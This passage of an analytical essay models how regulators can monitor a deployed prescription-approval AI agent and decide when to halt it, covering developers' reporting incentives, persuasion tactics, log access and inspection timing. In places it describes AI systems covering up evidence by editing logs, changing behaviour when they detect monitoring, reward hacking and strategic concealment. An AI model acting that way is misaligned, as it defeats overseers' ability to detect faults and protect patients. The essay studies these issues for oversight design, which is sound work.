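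A regulator that *could* commit itself would do better with random inspections. In the illustrative example, it would inspect once every 100 days on average instead of after every 11 days of compliance. Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to get closer to this. One body can schedule the inspections while another carries them out and bears the cost, as in German banking supervision. Or the regulator can inspect a fixed share of a large group of firms each year and publish the results, so that everyone can see whether it is still inspecting. There are probably too few frontier AI developers for that, though a regulator could sample from the much larger number of deployed systems.

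The scheme would need changes before it could govern an AI agent. Inspections on a known date are a weak deterrent when lapses are short, and a developer might be able to patch a deployed agent the night before an inspection. A firm in the model also keeps operating while it pays its daily fine, whereas a regulator would often want to restrict or pause the agent. The model treats compliance as all or nothing, so it leaves out a developer that reports a small fault to suspend the inspections that would have found a larger one. It also assumes that the firm always knows its own state, so it does not address Dye's problem.

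### The incentive not to look

The main objection to strict reporting duties is that they can give developers a reason to stay ignorant. A developer can't report what it hasn't found, and if the law punishes only knowing concealment, its safest course may be to leave the logs unread. In models like the one in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), the sender, here the developer, decides what evidence to gather before deciding whether to disclose it. The developer therefore chooses the probability that it knows (k in the formula above).

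In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) studied this problem among polluting firms. Commentators had suggested that firms audit themselves too rarely because they fear that regulators will use the findings against them. Pfaff and Sanchirico separate the incentive to test for a problem from the incentive to correct it, and show that the usual remedies are inadequate. They propose making the fine depend on how hard the firm investigated.

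A higher penalty for concealment doesn't solve the problem, because a developer can avoid the penalty by not searching for a shift. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has shifted, a thorough search of the logs costs 5, and the developer will report any shift it finds, giving up 210 in profit. Searching then has an expected cost of 5 + 0.10 × 210 = 26. Not searching costs nothing, because the penalty F applies only if the developer knew of the shift. Raising F from 420 to 4,200 changes neither cost, so not searching is still cheaper.

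If the developer is liable for any shift it should have found, and a shift has an even chance of being discovered later, the penalty must be at least 26/(0.10 × 0.5) = 520 for liability to work. A duty to keep and search logs works with much smaller penalties, because the regulator can punish a missing search whether or not the agent has shifted. A fine just above 26 is enough if an auditor always notices a missing search, or just above 52 if the auditor notices half the time.

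I know of no equally easy way to deal with a token search, in which the developer runs a query it expects to return nothing. The regulator would have to specify the search or test its quality, perhaps by secretly sending the agent some unsafe requests through an ordinary pharmacy account and checking whether the developer's search finds the ones the agent approved.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have all adopted reporting duties for developers of the most advanced AI models:

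| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
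| EU Code of Practice, which is voluntary | Serious incidents, by type of harm | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The fifteen-day limit in the AI Act that Perez describes belongs to the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems.

These deadlines are long compared with the about 20 days the daily check takes to detect a shift. A report that arrives 15 days after discovery comes before that check detects the shift only if the developer discovers it within five days. With a 72-hour deadline, the report would still come first if discovery took two weeks.

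The definitions leave larger gaps. California's law, for example, covers a model that deceives its developer only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. *Deviant Machines* concludes that nearly all the incidents it discusses appear to fall outside the law, though it leaves a final judgment to a separate legal analysis. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader but still centres on actual harm. Forty unsafe approvals that a pharmacist happened to catch would probably trigger none of these duties.

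A regulator should therefore infer very little from a developer's silence under such laws. If only 5% of harmful shifts meet the legal definition, silence from a developer that notices everything and always obeys the law lowers the regulator's probability of a harmful shift only from 20% to 19.2%. SB 53 does require something closer to a regular statement, since large developers must send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

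The penalties also look small when entered into the reporting condition. SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. With an even chance of exposure and a 42-day delay, the maximum penalty deters concealment only if the system earns less than about $12,000 a day. The penalty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day. Lawsuits and lost customers may add far more to F than the fine. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On the same assumptions, a 3% fine would deter concealment unless the system's daily profit exceeded about 13% of the company's daily turnover.

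EU law also does more to answer the objection about ignorance. The AI Act requires providers of these models to track, document and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine them for negligent as well as intentional violations. In California, the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can raise q, the probability that somebody exposes a concealed shift. Suppose an investigation alone has a 20% chance of exposing it, and ten employees know about it, each with an independent 5% chance of telling the regulator. The probability of exposure rises to about 52%, and the penalty needed to deter concealment falls from 1,050 to about 403. An early tip also shortens D. The developer can respond by telling fewer people. If only two employees know, the probability falls to about 28% and the necessary penalty rises to about 755.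 In practice, colleagues' decisions aren't independent, since they share the same managers and the same fears about their careers.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) reported that employees and contracted evaluators of AI companies had no whistleblower protection, and that many of them had signed non-disclosure agreements. It also found no clear place in government to send a voluntary report. SB 53 has since closed part of this gap in California. It protects certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, and requires the state to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents.

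The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who found the forty unsafe approvals while running a query for another purpose might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law may protect her if she reports a breach of the law. Outside evaluators are in a weaker position. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* notes that evaluators and companies had no clear way to settle disagreements about how serious a finding was. It also warns that people without a trusted channel may go public too early and alert malicious users to a dangerous capability.

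## A developer who wants the monitor to wait

A developer can lengthen the monitor's wait without hiding anything it must report by law. Suppose the regulator is close to halting the prescription agent. The company can say that all is well, promise a thorough test next month, or publish a safety statistic of its own design. The regulator knows that the company profits from delay, but it may still learn something from what the company says. Economists have studied how much it can learn, using several models that differ mainly in what the informed side can prove or promise.

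### Advice that nobody can check

*Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) gives the example of a chief executive deciding when to close a plant. The local manager knows the right date but prefers a later one because closure would force him to relocate. He can say anything at any time, without proof or penalty, which economists call *cheap talk*. The executive can't pay him for good advice or commit to following it.

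The manager still often reveals the right date exactly, but only after it has passed. Suppose the right date is equally likely to fall anywhere between 12 and 24 months from now, and the manager always wants to close the plant a month and a half after it. He says "wait" until his preferred date and then says "close". The executive can then work out that the right date was a month and a half ago. She can't go back, and waiting longer would make the error worse, so she closes the plant at once. Because she closes it on the date he prefers, the manager has no reason to speak earlier or later.

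If the manager still hasn't said "close" after 22.5 months, the executive closes the plant anyway, because the right date must lie between 21 and 24 months and 22.5 is the middle of that range. The range of dates he doesn't reveal is always twice as long as the delay he wants, so a manager who wanted a delay of six months or more would reveal nothing, and she would close at 18 months. In this example, her average squared error is about 1.9 months squared, compared with about 5.3 if the manager could speak only once, at the start, and 12 if he never spoke.

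A manager who wanted to close early would be less helpful. When he said "close", the executive would realise that the right date was still ahead and wait, so he would have a reason to mislead her. Honest advice on timing is therefore easier to get from someone who favours delay, as most developers do. Grenadier and colleagues also find that the executive never gains by handing the decision to a manager who favours delay. By the same reasoning, a regulator shouldn't let developers decide when to withdraw their own systems merely because they know more.

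Part of this result still holds when the private information is the time of a change. If the developer says "halt", the regulator will halt at once, because it can't undo the harm already done and each further day adds more. But the developer may never say it. The plant manager eventually wants the plant to close, whereas the prescription developer earns the same profit every day and never wants a halt if that profit exceeds its own share of the daily harm. It would then say "all is well" whether or not the system's behaviour had changed, so the regulator would learn nothing from the report.

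Suppose instead that lawsuits mount as more patients are harmed, so that the developer itself wants to stop six days after a shift. A regulator that waited for the developer to advise a halt would lose 6 × 10 = 60 on average, compared with 89 using the daily check alone, and would never order a false halt. The developer's advice is therefore better than the check if it comes no more than eight days after the shift. If it comes ten days after, the regulator loses 100, as much as if it had switched the agent off on the first day.

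The developer's "wait" also means something different from the manager's. In the plant example, the range of possible dates shrinks until the executive no longer needs advice. For the prescription agent, "wait" shows only that no shift happened more than six days ago. The chance of a more recent shift stays at about 6% however long the agent has run, so the regulator never reaches a date on which it should overrule the developer. Grenadier and colleagues describe a special case with the same feature, where the executive has all formal authority but the manager effectively chooses the date. Their manager knows everything from the start, but a developer must first notice the shift, which adds to the delay.

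A regulator's own tests can lead the developer to advise a halt sooner, even if they never detect the shift. In an extension of the model, the executive may learn the right closing date by herself at a random time. The manager then says "close" earlier, because he gains less from holding out when she may act without him.

### Tests and promises of tests

A company can also offer evidence instead of claims. In *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020) apply their model to a drug company that wants the US Food and Drug Administration to postpone a recall. The value of a recall depends on public news, which changes at random, and on a fact about the drug that neither side knows at first. The company can design tests of that fact and choose when to run them, but it must publish every result.

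If the company could bind itself, its best strategy would be to promise a full test later and reveal nothing until then. The promise would give the regulator a reason to wait, but the company might not want to keep it. Suppose the company wants to avoid a recall whatever the truth is, and the regulator has only two chances to order one. At the second, the company will reveal only as much as it needs to prevent the recall, and this information will be worth nothing to the regulator. The regulator foresees this and decides at the first chance as if no further test were coming. To prevent a recall then, the company has to release some information immediately, and it releases as little as possible. Orlov and colleagues call this "pipetting".

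Suppose that flags have raised the prescription regulator's posterior to 40%, above the 16.8% threshold. The developer offers a test that never fails a sound agent but misses 30% of shifts. The test has a 72% chance of coming out clean, which would lower the posterior to 16.8%, where the regulator is indifferent between halting the agent and letting it continue. A perfect test would come out clean only 60% of the time, so the developer prefers the weaker one. The regulator gains nothing from the weaker test, because its expected loss is 60 whether it halts the agent immediately or waits for the result and acts on it. The next flag will raise the posterior again, and the developer will need another test.

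A company's promise to test later becomes credible when the company and the regulator disagree less. A company that would itself want to recall a clearly dangerous drug will run a full test once the public news is bad enough, so the regulator can wait for it. The regulator benefits from the company's information only when the disagreement is small, while the company benefits either way. Over a longer period, a company may start with weak tests and end with a decisive one and a voluntary recall. It may also hire an outside laboratory, which makes a promise of future tests harder to break. The model predicts that outsourced trials will be more informative than in-house ones but will come much later. The evidence Orlov and colleagues cite from real recalls is anecdotal.

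AI developers are least likely to meet the assumption that every result must be published. If the prescription developer can run its 30%-miss test three times in private and show the regulator one clean result, a shifted agent has a 66% chance of producing one, provided the runs are independent. The clean result should then lower the probability that the agent has shifted only from 40% to about 30%. The model also assumes that the hidden fact never changes. A perfect test can settle whether a drug has a certain side effect, but a prescription agent that passes a perfect test today still has a 26% chance of shifting within 30 days.

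*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) seems at first to contradict the claim that promises matter. In its model, a sender knows a fixed fact and wants to influence when a receiver stops. A sender that can't make binding promises about the future can do as well as one that can, as long as it controls the information it releases at each moment. It does this by releasing some information early. A better-informed receiver has more to gain from stopping at once, so it stays only if the sender keeps supplying valuable information. Because the sender can't take back what it has revealed, its early disclosure forces it to give the receiver more valuable information later.

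This method can fail when the sender learns the facts over time. Koh and colleagues give the example of a worker who should stop to read an email once it has arrived. The sender can see the mailbox but wants her to keep working. The email arrives at a constant rate and then stays in the mailbox, so the example has the same structure as a change time. On Monday, the sender can't disclose whether the email will arrive on Friday, because it doesn't know. Koh and colleagues accept that the sender then needs binding promises to carry out its best policy.

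For the prescription agent, the developer might bind itself to report every shift exactly eight days late. The regulator would accept, because it would lose 80 on average, compared with 89 with its own check. Without the binding promise, the developer would prefer to stay silent when the eighth day came. Even a binding promise can be worth little to the regulator. Koh and colleagues prove that when the sender always wants more delay, its best policy leaves the receiver no better off than with no information from the sender. If the regulator set the terms instead, it could bind the developer to report each shift within a day, which would reduce the regulator's average loss to 10 or less.

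### Data that the developer designs

Budkuley and Choudhari give the informed side still more power, in a model with a true change time. The sender, which is the fund in their rating agency example, designs all the data the receiver will see. It fixes in advance one probability distribution for the data before the change and another for the data after it. The receiver can pay for probes, such as a forensic audit of the fund's accounts, and the sender fixes a pair of distributions for each kind of probe. The receiver faces the same two penalties as in Shiryaev's problem, c1 for a false halt and c2 for each period of delay, and wants to minimise the average total of these penalties and what it pays for probes.

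It should halt at the first time t at which

ρₜ ≥ B(μₜ)

where ρₜ is the posterior, μₜ is the receiver's full set of beliefs about the change time, and B is a threshold that may vary with those beliefs. The variation seems unnecessary, because the paper also assumes a constant hazard rate and independent observations, for which a fixed threshold should be enough.

The receiver knows both distributions, so the sender can't make it too optimistic or pessimistic on average, and can only choose how the receiver's beliefs spread around that average. In an example by Budkuley and Choudhari, the receiver puts a 20% chance on a change at time 1 and will stop then only if the chance is at least 30%. A well-designed signal turns the 20% into either 0 or 30%, with probabilities of one third and two thirds. The sender benefits only if the change comes at time 1 and the receiver stops at time 1, and the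 signal raises its expected payoff from 0 to 0.2. This sender wants the receiver to stop on time and would also get 0.2 by telling the truth, though Budkuley and Choudhari present the gain as a benefit of deception.

A developer that wants a long run may also have reasons to be informative. The following figures use the running example, with a shift after about 100 days on average:

| What the regulator learns | Average time the agent runs | Regulator's average loss |
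|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 days | 95 |
| The result of the daily check | About 23 days | 89 |
| Every shift, eight days late | About 108 days | 80 |
| Every shift, at once | About 100 days | 0 |

If the developer made the data useless, the regulator would halt the agent after ten days, because by then the chance of an unseen shift would be too high. With immediate and truthful reports, the agent would run until it shifted. The developer gains about 77 days by moving from the daily check to honest reports. It would prefer the eight-day lag, but that adds only eight more days. A developer that gives the regulator no useful information may therefore lose most of its income to false halts.

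Budkuley and Choudhari also claim in their introduction that the receiver's power to probe strictly lowers the sender's best result, but in their proof they argue only that it can't raise that result. Even this weaker claim depends on the sender being free to design any data it likes, since such a sender could supply whatever a probe would reveal. A developer without that freedom may benefit from a probe if its system is sound but nobody trusts its word.

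A probe is most valuable to the regulator when the decision is close. Suppose the probe is an audit of the logs that gives a conclusive answer without interrupting the service. If the regulator would otherwise halt, the audit is worth about 11 × (1 − p), where p is the posterior probability that the agent is unsound and 11 is the value of a sound agent to the regulator. That is about 9 at the threshold of 16.8%, 6.6 at 40% and 4.4 at 60%. A developer that releases just enough information to prevent a halt keeps the posterior near the threshold, where an audit is worth most.

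The model's least realistic premise is that the sender commits in advance to how it will produce data. In the rating example, the fund knows when its asset has failed, but it keeps producing data from the distribution it chose earlier. A real fund would be tempted to keep producing the "before" data after the failure. The prescription developer could do the same by redefining "unsafe" after a shift, so that its published rate of unsafe approvals stayed at 5%. The regulator's CUSUM score would then behave as it did before the shift. The premise is reasonable only if someone else controls the data, such as when the regulator defines the statistic and an independent firm calculates it from logs that the developer can't edit.

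In *Dynamic Signaling in Wald Options* (2024), Cetemen and Margaria drop the commitment and make interference expensive. The sender knows a fixed fact, and the decision maker watches a noisy public signal of it and chooses when to act. The sender can push the signal in its favour but gives up income while doing so. Their main example is a company that lowers its prices to convince a possible competitor that demand is weak. The competitor takes this incentive into account.

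How much the sender interferes depends on each side's patience. A sender that is patient enough pushes the signal as far as it can, whatever the truth is. If the decision maker becomes very patient and the sender doesn't, the decision maker waits until it is almost certain. Persuasion then takes too long to be worth the effort, so the sender stops interfering. If both become very patient at the same rate, the sender again interferes as much as it can.

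The developer of a prescription system could interfere by assigning extra pharmacists to the kinds of request that the regulator tends to check. Suppose this cuts the flag rate from 5% to 2% before a shift and from 20% to 10% after it. A regulator that knows about the pharmacists should multiply the odds of a shift by 5 for each flag instead of 4, but it will see fewer flags. The average evidence per day after a shift falls from 0.14 to about 0.08, so detection takes longer even though nobody has deceived the regulator.

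Interference can also harm the sender. In another example by Cetemen and Margaria, an employee works harder to win a promotion. His results then become a better guide to his ability, so his employer sets a stricter standard, and a patient employee would do better if he could commit to not making the extra effort. Applying these findings to a monitor requires caution, because patience in the model means valuing future payoffs almost as much as present ones, and the decision maker suffers no daily harm while it waits. A regulator that loses 10 for every day after a shift can't wait for near-certainty, so it can't count on outlasting the developer.

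### When either side can stop

A developer can also withdraw its system before the monitor orders it to. Mathematicians model this kind of situation as a *Dynkin game*, which either player can end by stopping. *Dynkin Games with Incomplete and Asymmetric Information* (De Angelis, Ekström and Glover, 2020) analyses a game in which both players watch the same random process but only one knows its underlying trend. When either player stops, the informed player pays the uninformed one an amount that depends on the current value of the process. For any given value, the payment is at least as large when the informed player stops first as when the uninformed player does.

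The uninformed player learns from the process and from the fact that the other player hasn't stopped. If the informed player always stopped under one trend and never under the other, her behaviour would reveal the trend. She therefore stops at random, at a rate that reveals her information gradually. The uninformed player doesn't need to randomise, having no private information to hide.

Suppose the prescription regulator's posterior probability that an agent has shifted is 25%, and a developer with a sound agent never withdraws it. If developers always withdrew shifted agents, the regulator could trust any agent still running, which would tempt a developer with a shifted agent to keep it running too. If such a developer withdraws with a probability of 39%, an agent that is still running has a 16.8% chance of having shifted, which is just low enough for the regulator to let it continue. The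 developer's decision to keep the agent running changes the posterior as much as a weak test would.

The game is *zero-sum*, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. This fits a developer and a monitor poorly. Both lose when the monitor halts a sound agent, because the developer loses its profit and patients lose the service. Their interests conflict mainly after a shift. In the running example, replacing the daily check with immediate, truthful reports reduces the regulator's loss from 89 to 0 and lets the agent run about four times as long. A zero-sum model can't represent this gain for both sides, so it would make the developer look more hostile to disclosure than it has reason to be. The trend in this game is also fixed from the start, so it corresponds to a built-in fault.

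The outcome is harder to predict when the game is not zero-sum. Gaitsgori and Groenewald (2025), in *A Dynkin Game with Independent Processes and Private Information*, study a game in which each player watches a private random process and the first to stop receives a reward that depends on its own process. They find infinitely many equilibria (pairs of strategies that neither player wants to change) in which both players expect infinite rewards. When the reward is proportional to the value of the process, at least one player stops immediately in every equilibrium with finite expected rewards. Their players are rivals in a race, like two companies developing the same product, so the result has little bearing on regulators. They also report that very few results exist for stopping games in which each side has private observations, so a regulator has no standard solution to use.

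### Reassurance and deadlines

When a developer says that a shift is harmless, the monitor should ask how likely the developer would have been to say the same after a harmful one. A developer that would never want a halt would say it either way, so its reassurance is worthless as evidence. If the developer offers a test result, the monitor needs to know how often the test misses harmful shifts and how many times the developer ran it.

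The timing of reassurance is also informative. A developer that runs tests only when a halt is near, and whose results always leave just enough doubt to continue, is behaving like the strongly biased company that Orlov and colleagues describe. One such test proves little, because a developer with a sound agent also has good reason to respond to suspicion, but a repeated pattern is more worrying. Early openness is weak evidence that the developer will remain open, since *Getting the Agent to Wait* (2024) describes a sender that gains by releasing some information early to keep the receiver waiting until later periods, when keeping it waiting becomes easier.

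Promises of future evidence are the hardest kind of reassurance to handle, because each new promise can be worth waiting for even after the last one has failed. Suppose the regulator's posterior is 20%, halting now has an expected loss of 80, and the developer promises a conclusive test. If the regulator ignores the daily check in the meantime, waiting is better than halting only if the result arrives within about five days.

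The five days pass, and the developer asks for one more. The posterior has risen to about 24%. Halting now has an expected loss of 76, while waiting a day for a conclusive result has an expected loss of about 69, so the regulator agrees. The harm of the past five days doesn't affect this comparison, because the regulator can't undo it. The next day, the developer asks again. If the regulator believes each time that the result will come the next day, it will keep agreeing for about eight weeks, until the posterior passes 54%. The expected harm over that period is more than 200, over twice the loss from a false halt. A sensible regulator would stop believing the developer sooner, but it would have to judge each excuse, some of which would be true.

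With a binding deadline, the regulator no longer has to decide each day whether to halt the agent or keep waiting. It announces that it will halt the agent on a fixed date unless a specified test has cleared it, and that no reason for delay will change this. A developer with a sound agent then has good reason to finish the test in time, and one whose agent's behaviour has shifted can delay the halt only until the deadline.

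The monitor should set the deadline for the developer's report. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (2022) analyses a project in which the informed side promises to report on progress by an interim deadline. If the informed side chooses the deadline, it picks one so late that the other side's expected gain is zero. The prescription developer would similarly ask for about five days, which would give the regulator an expected loss of about 78.5, only slightly better than the 80 from halting immediately. With a one-day deadline, the expected loss is about 72.5.

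A short deadline can make the test worse, because a realistic trial on long tasks may need several days and a rushed one may miss the fault. The deadline should therefore be the shortest time in which a competent team could run the required test, as estimated by someone other than the developer. If the regulator cannot wait that long, it should halt or restrict the agent while the test runs.

A deadline must bind the monitor as well as the developer. When the date arrives, waiting one more day will look as worthwhile as it did before, and a developer that expects the monitor to give in has little reason to hurry. The rule should make the halt automatic and leave any extension to a separate body that the developer hasn't been lobbying. The agent could also shift the day after a deadline passes, so the developer has to meet a new one at regular intervals for as long as the agent runs.

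## Designing the monitor's access

A deadline limits how long a developer can keep the monitor waiting, but the monitor still depends on evidence that the developer supplies. Access to the developer's records would let the monitor gather evidence itself. That access carries risks, since logs contain patients' details and thieves may steal the model's weights. The regulator of the prescription agent therefore has to decide what it needs to see, how often, and on what terms.

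### What access is worth

The simplest measure of access is the detection delay it removes. Suppose a check on the developer's logs raises a flag with probability 0.60 after the shift, instead of the daily check's 0.20, because it covers thousands of real requests. Before the shift, both raise one with probability 0.05. The average evidence per day after the shift then rises from 0.14 to

0.60 × ln(0.60/0.05) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.95) ≈ 1.14

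At one false alarm a year, the first-order formula gives a delay of ln(365)/1.14, or about 5 days instead of 42.

A developer also gains less from concealment when the delay is shorter. In the earlier example, the penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile was 10 per day of delay, so the shorter delay reduces it from 420 to about 52.

The formula overestimates the gain, as it did the delay. For the log check, the regulator can use a CUSUM score that adds 3 for a flag and subtracts 1 for a clean day, and halt the agent when the score reaches 6. An exact calculation gives one false alarm every 374 days and a delay of about 4 daily checks. The exact delay for the original check was about 20, so access to the logs saves 16 days rather than the 37 the formula gives. The necessary penalty falls from about 200 to 41.

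Another way to value access is by how much it lowers the regulator's average total loss. With the log check and the best threshold, that loss is about 44, compared with 89 for the original check. The logs are worth the difference, about 45 days of good service. If the loss of privacy and the cost of staff over the agent's life come to less than that, the regulator should want the access. The regulator would also be more patient, raising its threshold for a halt from 16.8% to about 73%, because good evidence is worth waiting for.

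Raising the flag probability again, from 0.60 to 0.90, would shorten the delay only from about 5 days to 2.5, so prompt delivery of the logs matters more at that point. If the logs arrive a week late, the delay rises from 5 days to 12. If they arrive in quarterly bundles, the regulator waits about 45 days on average after a shift before it can see any trace of it in them, which is longer than the outside check takes. A regulator with limited bargaining power should ask for a daily feed before it asks for deeper records.

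### Access and penalties as substitutes

If the law caps the penalty at 100, a regulator can deter concealment with the logs but not with the outside check. Access can therefore partly make up for weak penalties. If the developer also pays 50 for the reported event itself, access lowers the necessary penalty from 520 to about 152, but no amount of access could bring it below 100. Penalties can't fully replace access either, because they don't deter a developer that can't pay or hasn't noticed the shift.

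The calculation assumes that access does not change the chance of exposure. In practice, access would probably raise that chance, since the logs also show what the developer could have known. With an 80% chance of exposure instead of 50%, a penalty of about 32 would be enough. The calculation also assumes that daily results are independent and that the regulator knows how often the log check raises flags.

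The most doubtful assumption is that the logs are complete. Developers can edit them, and the system might be able to as well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and called on developers to protect their observability tools as security-critical infrastructure. The regulator should therefore keep its outside check running. Using that check alongside the logs shortens the delay by only about half a day, but the check would still work if the logs had been altered.

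### When one form of access is better for every decision

Here the logs are at least as good as the outside check for any decision the regulator might face. The statistician David Blackwell showed in the 1950s that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision if and only if a user could reproduce the second source's signals by randomly altering the first's, without knowing the truth. The regulator could do this by discarding 69% of the logs' flags at random and adding a flag on 3.6% of the days the logs don't flag. The flag probabilities would then be 0.05 and 0.20, the same as for the outside check.

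Many pairs fail this test, and the better choice then depends on the decision the regulator faces. Suppose the regulator can have either the log check or a daily interview with a member of staff, who admits a problem with probability 0.30 after a shift and almost never (0.001) before one. An admission would raise a posterior of 5% to about 94%, while a flag from the logs would raise it only to 39%. For a permanent shutdown, the regulator might prefer the interviews. But if it has paused the agent at a posterior of 20% and needs to bring that below 2%, it would need three clean log checks or eight clean interviews.

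*Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) applies the test to an AI agent that is either honest or misbehaving in one of two ways, such as reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) or strategic concealment. The three possibilities are equally likely. The monitor sees one of two signals, called red and blue here, and either leaves the agent running or restricts it.

| The agent's conduct | Chance of red under system P | Chance of red under system Q |
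|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 50% |
| First kind of misbehaviour | 80% | 60% |
| Second kind of misbehaviour | 20% | 27% |

System P is useless for deciding whether to restrict the agent, even though it separates every pair of rows more sharply than system Q. Under P, a red signal makes one kind of misbehaviour more likely and the other less likely, and the two effects cancel, so the chance of misbehaviour is two thirds whichever signal the monitor sees. Under Q, the chance is 63% after red and 69% after blue. Liu's monitor scores 2 for leaving an honest agent running and 1 for restricting a misbehaving one, so its break-even point is a two-thirds chance of misbehaviour. Its average score is 0.667 with P and 0.711 with Q. If it instead had to identify which kind of misbehaviour a known offender had committed, it would be right 80% of the time with P and 67% with Q.

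Liu proves that P never becomes better for every decision, however many independent observations the monitor collects. He also shows that a monitor with a higher detection rate for every fault isn't necessarily better. In his example, each of two monitors names the true fault with some probability and otherwise gives a random report. The probabilities for the two faults are 40% and 80% for one monitor, and 39% and 10% for the other. The monitor with the higher rates can't reproduce the other's reports, because to make its reports of the second fault less reliable it would have to mix them with reports of the first, which would then become too unreliable.

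His proposed rule for an AI agent is less convincing. It restricts the agent if a particular signal appears anywhere in a block of tasks. An honest agent gives that signal half the time, so the rule would restrict it in 97% of five-task blocks, more often than it would restrict one of the two kinds of misbehaving agent. This gives a developer little reason to keep its agent honest.

If a regulator keeps its present access and adds more, its information can't get worse, since it can ignore the addition. If the developer offers to replace one kind of access with another, the regulator should first list the decisions it will have to make, including whether to restart the agent, and compare how well the two would inform each one.

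### When to look

Reading logs takes little effort once the feed exists. Staff interviews and audits of the developer's safeguards take days, so the regulator has to choose when to do them. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) study a regulator that commits in advance to a plan of inspections. A firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, but the firm can make high quality more likely through effort that the regulator can't see. Each inspection has a fixed cost and reveals the true quality to everyone. The firm is rewarded through its reputation and faces no fines.

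If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at regular intervals. Random dates sometimes fall close together, and the regulator learns little from an inspection soon after the last one because quality has probably not changed. Suppose the prescription regulator can run one audit every 30 days on average, and an audit always detects any shift that has occurred. With fixed dates, a shift goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average. If an audit is equally likely on any day, the average is about 30 days.

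If the regulator mainly wants the firm to make an effort, it should inspect at random, with the same probability at every moment. A firm that knows the date can neglect its work after one inspection and improve it just before the next, which Varas and colleagues call window dressing. When both aims matter, the best policy combines fixed and random timing. After each inspection, the firm has a "holiday" of fixed length, with no inspections. The regulator then inspects some firms immediately and draws the rest at random from a pool.

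Random dates have another advantage when the firm's task is to prevent accidents. A firm that neglects this task may have an accident that ends its business before the inspection happens, so it gives little weight to a distant inspection. If neglect brings a 5% daily chance of such an accident, an inspection fixed for day 30 has only a 21% chance of coming before the accident. If the inspection instead has an equal chance of happening each day, with the same average wait, the figure rises to 39%, because the inspection sometimes comes early. A fixed date is a stronger threat when the work is meant to produce a breakthrough, such as a new product, because neglect prolongs that kind of project.

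If audits are unreliable, the regulator should leave a gap after each one before the next can occur at random. An audit held the day after one that missed some past neglect will probably miss it too. If neglect makes accidents only slightly more likely, fixed intervals are better than random ones.

A monitor can also miss new trouble if it looks only where its data already indicate trouble. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, study a monitor that gets data only when it looks. The environment switches at random between high and low risk, and people have opportunities to break the rules only when the risk is high. Detecting a violation therefore proves that the risk is high, while a period of monitoring that detects none lowers the monitor's estimate of the risk.

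Che and colleagues find that a monitor that uses its data only to decide whether monitoring is worth its cost today does no better in the long run than one that ignores the data. If the average risk is too low to justify monitoring, it eventually stops looking and can't learn if the risk later rises. If the average risk does justify monitoring, it cuts back only to the point where the money saved equals the extra harm. The best policy also counts the value of learning. As its estimate of the risk falls to a cutoff, the monitor reduces its effort but keeps looking just enough to hold the estimate there.

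This wish to learn also deters violations, because people know that the monitor has its own reason to keep checking. The extra deterrence disappears if they can see the same data as the monitor, and a developer nearly can, because it often knows what an audit of its own records has found. The model also assumes that each offender acts rarely and ignores how its actions affect future monitoring, which fits a large group of users better than a single company. The finding about learning holds despite both objections, so the regulator should set a minimum level of checking that applies however many results come back clean.

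The monitor should hide which records it examines. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, recommends collecting evidence through a one-way channel and keeping the findings from the AI agent, because a capable agent that detects monitoring may change its behaviour. Lu is writing about tests before deployment, but the same design would suit a log feed.

*Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) goes further and lets an employer design the evidence itself. The cheapest way to keep an employee working is to look for rare but strong signs of shirking and dismiss him as soon as one appears. These signs should become rarer and more precise the longer he stays, since he has more to lose. A regulator shouldn't relax its monitoring of an AI system in this way. A prescription agent with a constant hazard of 1% a day is as likely to shift on any given day in its third year as in its first week.

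The regulator should have two timetables for a deployed AI system, one for checking its behaviour and one for auditing the developer's safeguards. The system's behaviour can change regardless of what the developer does, so the behaviour checks are mainly for gathering information. They should be regular and close to daily, with an extra one after every update. The developer's work on its safeguards, such as searching logs and maintaining filters, is meant to prevent accidents, so the regulator should audit that work at random times. If the regulator can't commit itself to random audits, the predictable timetable that Achim and Knoepfle recommend is safer.

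### Levels of access

Outsiders can study a system at several levels, each with its own gaps:

| Access | What it adds | What it misses | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The monitor's own test requests | Rare faults and most real requests | The developer recognises the tests |
| Logs and incident records | Real requests and past failures | Anything nobody recorded | Exposure of users' private data |
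| Internal evaluations | Results from the developer's own tests | Harms the developer never tested for | The developer selects the results |
| Model weights | Unlimited tests, without filters, and study of the model's internal workings | Real requests, tools and system prompts | Theft |
| Embedded evaluators | What staff noticed, and when | Anything they have no time or permission to examine | Leaks, and evaluators who grow too close to the company |

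The most intrusive access isn't always the most useful for deciding when to halt a system. A copy of the weights can help a monitor find a fault that was present from the start, but it contains no record of recent user requests. For the prescription agent, the logs would probably shorten the delay before a halt far more than the weights would, and a thief couldn't run the model from leaked logs.

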